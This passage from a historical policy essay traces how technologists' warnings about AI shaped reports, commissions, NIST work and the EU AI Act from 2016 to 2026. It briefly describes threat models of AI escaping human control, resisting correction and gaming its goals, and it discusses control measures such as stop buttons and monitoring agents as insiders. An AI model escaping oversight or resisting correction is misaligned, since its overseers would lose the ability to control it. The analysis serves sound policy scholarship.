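The best case for the outsiders' influence is that they helped attract money and attention. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on whether AI could threaten humanity's survival, says publicity for *Superintelligence* may have helped bring in researchers and funding. Gates and Musk had both praised the book. Christiano's grant is a definite example of the funding. The letter also gave cautious researchers a respectable document to cite, and two of the four programmes cited it.

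But Burden's history is mostly about other people. It begins with speculation by writers such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion", then concentrates on Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. Burden also attributes much of the later growth to the success of deep networks after 2012, which would have drawn people to the subject whatever Musk had said.

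AI researchers had also met the problems in their own work. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published a "call to arms" asking their colleagues to find a formal way of stopping programs from harming people. In 2002 two researchers reported that an automatic design process, meant to produce a circuit that kept time, had instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Researchers did not need to have read Wiener to see that this circuit had met its goal in the wrong way. The Google engineers said their paper drew on lessons learned "day to day".

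Sociological research provides evidence about how people join the AI safety field and why they stay. Some of it describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. This work finds that the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another, and that members carry its ideas into companies, universities and government. In this account, a student might join a reading group, read *Superintelligence*, follow the forums and go on to work at an AI company.

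This approach explains well how the community sustains itself but is less good at showing where its ideas came from, because it covers only the community's own activities. The research also leaves out parallel groups, such as researchers who study the harm AI does now, so it cannot show whether those groups depend less on famous supporters.

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, became a major source of funds for the AI safety community. The exchange went bankrupt the same year and its grant-making fund closed, but the community's influence kept growing. Although rich outsiders have paid for a good deal of AI safety research, this suggests that by then the field could survive losing one of them.

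Reference lists may miss some of the influence these technologists had. Someone who read *Superintelligence* because Musk recommended it, and later wrote papers on reward hacking, would have no reason to cite Musk. A survey of what first interested researchers in the subject could help, but the answers would depend on memory, and many people who heard of the book in 2014 would have heard of it from several sources around the same time.

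## What policy makers took from them

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a committee of British MPs each published a report on AI. Both reports mention fears like those Musk, Gates and Wozniak had aired in 2014 and 2015, but most of the recommendations are about testing, explanations, research and skills.

### Washington and London in 2016

Officials wrote the American report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), after five public workshops and 161 written responses. They noted that "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders", whom they did not name, had highlighted the fear of uncontrollable superintelligent machines. They concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

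They gave two reasons. They thought AI that could match people at every mental task was at least decades away. They also thought the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified, which meant dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and paying for research on later ones. The first reason looks much weaker now that general-purpose models write most of the code at some companies and prove famous theorems. The second is a better argument, but it covers only measures that are worth having in either case, such as better testing. It doesn't cover a limit on the size of models, which might be essential if the fears were justified but would be a waste if they were groundless.

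The officials sought safety advice mainly from people who worked on AI. Dario Amodei spoke at their workshop in Pittsburgh, and they quoted at length the five problems his paper illustrated with a cleaning robot. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, argued that because the algorithms were opaque, developers should list many possible bad outcomes and write tests to rule out each one.

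An example the officials took from the researcher Moritz Hardt shows how easily such a list can miss something. A website uses a program that learns to detect false names, and the program finds that a first name nobody else uses is often invented. Suppose 9,900 users share 500 first names, while 100 users from a minority have names drawn at random from another 500. Almost everyone in the majority shares a first name with another user. But the chance that a minority user doesn't is (499/500)⁹⁹, or about 82%, so the program rejects about 82 real people, even though nobody was prejudiced and the data describe the population accurately. A test of overall accuracy would barely show the problem, because 82 errors among 10,000 users is less than 1%.

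The officials wrote that developers should not deploy a system unless they have "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable. They wanted AI developers to learn from the builders of aircraft, power plants and bridges, including how to make a safety case. This is the system-safety framing, but the discussion of safety engineering doesn't cite Leveson or Neumann. Its only engineering reference is a 1990 article by the software engineer Mary Shaw on how a craft matures into a profession.

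The duties were light. Federal agencies that used AI for important decisions about people should "take extra care" and rely on evidence from testing. A 2016 notice from the privacy group EPIC, *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the officials' conclusion that practitioners must also keep AI systems "governable" and "understandable".

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee heard 12 witnesses and received 67 written submissions for its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The report quotes a warning by Hawking, Russell and two other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be our worst mistake ever. But the MPs spent more time on ordinary failures. Professional bodies told them that developers should be able to "prove, test, measure and validate" a system before anyone used it. The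 MPs cited AlphaGo, which had beaten a champion with a move that nobody could fully explain, and noted that patients might want a better explanation than that for decisions about their care.

This case has a documented link to the 2015 campaign. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the Future of Life Institute submitted evidence jointly with two research centres at Oxford and Cambridge and a fourth group. Musk had given money to the institute, and Tallinn had co-founded both it and the Cambridge centre. The four groups asked for a commission modelled on Mary Warnock's inquiry into fertility treatment in the 1980s. The MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence but thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had proposed something similar, so the MPs might have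 recommended a commission without the joint submission. The government replied in January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, and never set up the commission in the form the MPs wanted.

### The computing society's principles

Three months after the two reports, the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published the *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). The ACM, a professional society, had asked Neumann to start his forum, and Cerf had been its president from 2012 to 2014. Because of these ties, the statement is the policy document that the outside technologists are most likely to have influenced, if they influenced any.

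The statement's only footnote cites a US Federal Trade Commission report on big data, and Parnas's column appeared nine months after the statement. Still, the council wrote about AI as software engineers would, warning that even well-engineered systems can fail because of bugs or changes in how they are used. In ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), the council's chair, Stuart Shapiro, blamed unintended bias partly on the complexity of software development.

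The most useful of the council's seven principles is that institutions should be responsible for decisions made by their algorithms "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithms work. Weizenbaum had complained in 1972 that nobody was responsible any longer for the machine's output. Under this principle, a bank that refused a loan could not escape blame by saying it didn't understand its own program. The council only "encouraged" explanations, and accepted that trade secrets could justify withholding details of the training data.

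The principles were not binding. ACM sent them to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, with its *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). In November 2022, ACM announced a new set of nine principles (ACM, 2022).

### Eric Schmidt's commission

Eric Schmidt went further than the other technologists in moving from commenting on AI to making policy. He trained as a software engineer and wrote his doctoral thesis at Berkeley on managing large software projects. He later worked with Bill Joy at Sun Microsystems and ran Google from 2001 to 2011. In May 2018 he told a conference in Paris that Musk was "exactly wrong" about AI because Musk did not understand its benefits. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) later that year,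 and Schmidt became its chairman.

The commission's final report came out in March 2021. Its seventh chapter, which NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* summarises, opens with the argument that if AI systems fail routinely or unpredictably, officers will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. The commissioners took the term "justified confidence" from an international standard on software assurance, under which people need stronger grounds for confidence the more they depend on a system.

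The commissioners described current AI as often "brittle" near the limits of its ability and said those limits were hard to identify in advance. Parnas had wanted engineers to tell users when a device could not be trusted. The commissioners wanted research on the same problem, but they did not tell agencies to wait for the results. In an approach close to Leveson's, they wanted engineers to design the rest of the system to limit the damage from a failure, with parts that check their own inputs and outputs.

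They also said the Pentagon's traditional testing was inadequate and that AI needed an "entirely new type". They recommended that the Pentagon test systems continuously and build new test ranges, including simulated ones. They also recommended that NIST supply measures and tools and keep them up to date, and that each department important to national security appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI.

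Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough. Suppose a program searches 10,000 images of vehicles, 100 of which are tanks. At a sensitive setting, it finds 90 tanks but also wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles, or 495, so only 15% of its alerts are right. At a stricter setting, it finds 70 tanks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, or about 50, so 58% of its alerts are right. The first setting may suit an analyst who checks every alert, but neither would be fit to aim a missile. An earlier NSCAI paper, *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), asked agencies to document such choices.

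That paper shows where the commission got many of its ideas. The abridged version's 75 endnotes cite the Google engineers on technical debt and Amodei and colleagues on accidents, but not Wiener, Weizenbaum, Parnas or Leveson. The paper compares a badly specified goal to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener had used in 1960, but credits the comparison to a 2015 article by Dietterich and Horvitz. Horvitz was a commissioner, as was Andrew Moore, who had recommended long lists of tests to the White House and had since moved to Google. The Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other groups sent the commission comments, which included a request to consider how AI could help against infectious disease.

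The commission's work on confidence had some effect. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) reports on a workshop that took its subject from the commission's phrase "justified confidence" and was organised with the academies' board on Army research. The National Academies also quoted the commission's demand for assurance in a separate study of testing for the Air Force.

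### Competition with China

NSCAI's *Final Report* had a chapter on testing, but its main message was urgency. The commissioners wrote that the government was not organising or investing to win "against a committed competitor", and that this was "not a time for incremental toggles" to research budgets. They wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. VentureBeat reported their conclusion that the United States could lose its military technical superiority to China within a decade, and quoted Schmidt as expecting the competition to increase.

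The commissioners saw no conflict between speed and testing, since nobody would adopt AI they did not trust. That is true of a general choosing between two suppliers in peacetime, but less true of one who believes that China will field a similar weapon next year, because each month of testing then seems to give up a month's lead. Such urgency can lead to deployment before testing is complete, as happened in 2004 when officials deployed a missile-defence system without complete tests.

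Critics also objected to Schmidt himself. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and investment firms connected with him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. His spokesperson said that he had complied fully with the disclosure rules, which did not require him to publish his holdings. EPIC had already won court rulings requiring the commission to release records and open its meetings.

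Even if he complied with the rules, they may still have been too weak. The public had good reason to know about his investments, particularly when the commission recommended spending billions on AI. His interests do not show that the advice was wrong, just as the missile-defence panel's interests did not show that its software would fail. They are also a poor explanation for the chapter on testing, which would have made AI more expensive to sell to the Pentagon.

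### Schmidt's paper of 2025

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They argued that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, give one country lasting dominance over the others, or escape control if AI systems took over AI research and improved too fast for anyone to supervise. Seven years earlier Schmidt had said Musk was wrong to worry about that kind of disaster.

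Their main proposal borrowed from nuclear deterrence. They expected any government that saw a rival close to superintelligence to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to race. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They also wanted to keep advanced chips and model files away from terrorists, and to build more chips in the United States. They opposed a secret American crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb, because China would notice and respond.

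The proposal depends on spies being able to identify the projects worth sabotaging. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government thinks a rival's project has a 10% chance of giving the rival permanent dominance, which it counts as a loss of 1,000, and that sabotage would bring retaliation, which it counts as a loss of 30. Sabotage prevents an expected loss of 100, so the threat is credible. But if spies cannot tell such a project from an ordinary data centre, and only one suspicious site in ten houses one, attacking a site prevents an expected loss of only 10. The government would do better not to attack, and the rival knows that. AI projects may be harder to identify than missile silos, which satellites can count, because a breakthrough in AI might consist of a few pages of code.

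The commission had asked whether an AI system would do what its operators intended, while the 2025 paper addresses what governments should do about systems that nobody may be able to contain. China is central to both. Schmidt still saw AI as a competition but was now also concerned about loss of control, so he argued for restraint on the most advanced systems and speed almost everywhere else.

### A voluntary framework and a binding law

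In January 2023, NIST published the framework for managing AI risk that Congress had told it to write. More than 240 organisations, including the ACM, commented on the drafts. In the framework, NIST advises organisations to assign responsibility for AI risk, identify the risks in each use, measure them and deal with them. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists the qualities a trustworthy system needs, starting with "valid and reliable" and including safety, security, transparency and fairness.

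NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* mostly uses the system-safety framing, but it is voluntary. Slides on the framework define risk by combining how likely an event is with how bad it would be. For example, if a bank wrongly refuses a loan in 1 of every 1,000 decisions and each mistake costs $5,000 to put right, the risk is $5 per decision. The definition is hard to apply to the danger that worried Musk, because nobody has a comparable figure for the probability of losing control of an AI system.

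NIST has since moved towards what Schmidt's commission asked for. In June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's reasoning, that it said supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July the agency launched a service that grades models on exclusive data. The commission had recommended regularly refreshed measures five years earlier, but by 2026 anyone testing AI could see that old tests become outdated, so NIST may have reached the same view independently.

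In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft guide to attacks on what it now calls "Super Intelligence (SI)" systems. Ten years earlier, officials had said superintelligence should not drive policy. The change is mainly in vocabulary, because in 2019 NIST had drafted a similar guide to attacks on machine learning.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety equipment. Article 13 requires the maker to supply instructions that state how accurate the system is and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, with a "stop" button or something similar, and asks that overseers know the system's limits and the temptation to trust it too much. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and resistance to errors and attacks,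 including adversarial examples of the kind Cerf described. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards were not ready.

Article 13 comes close to Parnas's demand that engineers tell users when they cannot trust a device, but it covers only known or foreseeable circumstances, which leaves out many of the failures he worried about. Article 14 partly addresses Wiener's objection to relying on an off switch because it covers the overseer's knowledge as well as the switch, though an overseer who understands a system perfectly may still be too slow to intervene.

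The Act's drafters drew on ethics guidelines from an expert group that the European Commission had appointed in 2018. Jaan Tallinn, a technologist who feared loss of control over AI, was in the group. His membership is evidence that he had access to policy makers, but he was only one of 52 members. His concern is easier to see in a later part of the Act, on the most powerful general-purpose models, where the preamble mentions "unintended issues of control". The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for the Act to cover such models.

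### Product safety and data protection

Perhaps these duties would exist even if none of the outside technologists had said anything. European law already required manufacturers of lifts, toys and medical devices to assess hazards, test products and write instructions. The AI Act uses the same system, including the CE mark on finished products. The White House officials likewise began with the existing rules for cars and aircraft.

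A French law of 1978 had already given people the right to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated decisions about them, and an EU directive of 1995 contained a similar right. The British MPs expected the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to create a "right to explanation". Some lawyers disputed that, but in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision used their data.

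Product law provides information to the buyer, and data-protection law provides it to the person affected by a decision. The AI Act does both. Article 13 provides information to the organisation that uses the system, like the manual for a lift, and Article 86 lets a rejected job applicant ask what part the system played. Parnas's rule would have gone further and kept many of these systems off the market. The older laws therefore explain Articles 13 and 15 better than Parnas's rule does. They also explain most of Article 14, because emergency stops on machines long predate the use of neural networks.

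The argument from product safety also reached people close to the 2015 campaign. In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, an article for the Future of Life Institute's website, Scherer (2017) pointed out that Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox before anyone knew what a virus was, and that doctors still prescribe antidepressants whose effects they only partly understand. Scherer concluded that companies should be able to sell opaque AI if they test it thoroughly, although the cost of testing might drive out small firms. In *Assessing the Risks of AI*, Regli also compared AI to cars and aircraft, and complained that stories about human extinction distract people from likelier harms.

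One weakness of the rival explanation is that some of the outside technologists had helped to shape those older rules. In 1973 an American government committee that included Weizenbaum published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, whose code of fair practice became a model for privacy laws around the world. Leveson's study of the Therac-25 became a standard lesson in why medical software needs regulation, and Koopman's UL 4600 is a product-safety standard. The technologists may therefore have had more influence on AI law through their work on databases and radiation machines than through anything they said about AI. The exception is loss of control, an idea that officials took from people who worried about AI in particular, since neither product law nor data-protection law had a rule for a machine that resists correction.

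### Warnings from the builders

By late 2026, some of the strongest language about controlling AI came from the companies that sell it. In October, "Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks", in The Next Web, reported that Microsoft's chief executive wanted businesses to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He also wanted an authorised person always to be able to stop the model mid-task.

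Nadella's proposal fits the system-safety framing and doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Companies already employ people without knowing what they are thinking, and limit what each one can do. But limits designed for people may not suit machines. A clerk who can approve payments of up to $5,000, and handles 20 a day, can lose at most $100,000 before someone checks the books in the evening. An AI agent that approves 20 a minute could lose $48 million in eight hours under the same limit. A company would also have to cap the total, and would need a second program to monitor the first, because no manager can follow 9,600 payments a day. It would also have to treat a thousand copies of one model more like one insider with a thousand employees' access than like a thousand separate employees.

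On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development", the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Musk, who in 2023 founded the company that is now SpaceX's AI division, was one of the people who made such warnings famous.

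People who build AI systems are better placed than Wiener or Joy were to know what those systems can do, and they have more to gain from what the public believes about them. Their warnings may be sincere, but they may also make a product sound powerful or encourage rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Warnings can also frighten customers and invite lawsuits, which is some reason to take them seriously.

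Courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it. Its leaders' warnings could help to show that they knew of a danger and carried on, but not how large the danger is, since a chief executive who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% is still guessing. Researchers used to say that people like Musk and Hawking did not understand AI, but a company can hardly say that about the person who runs it. It can still argue that its leader was speculating, or that Congress, not a judge in San Francisco, should decide whether AI development stops.
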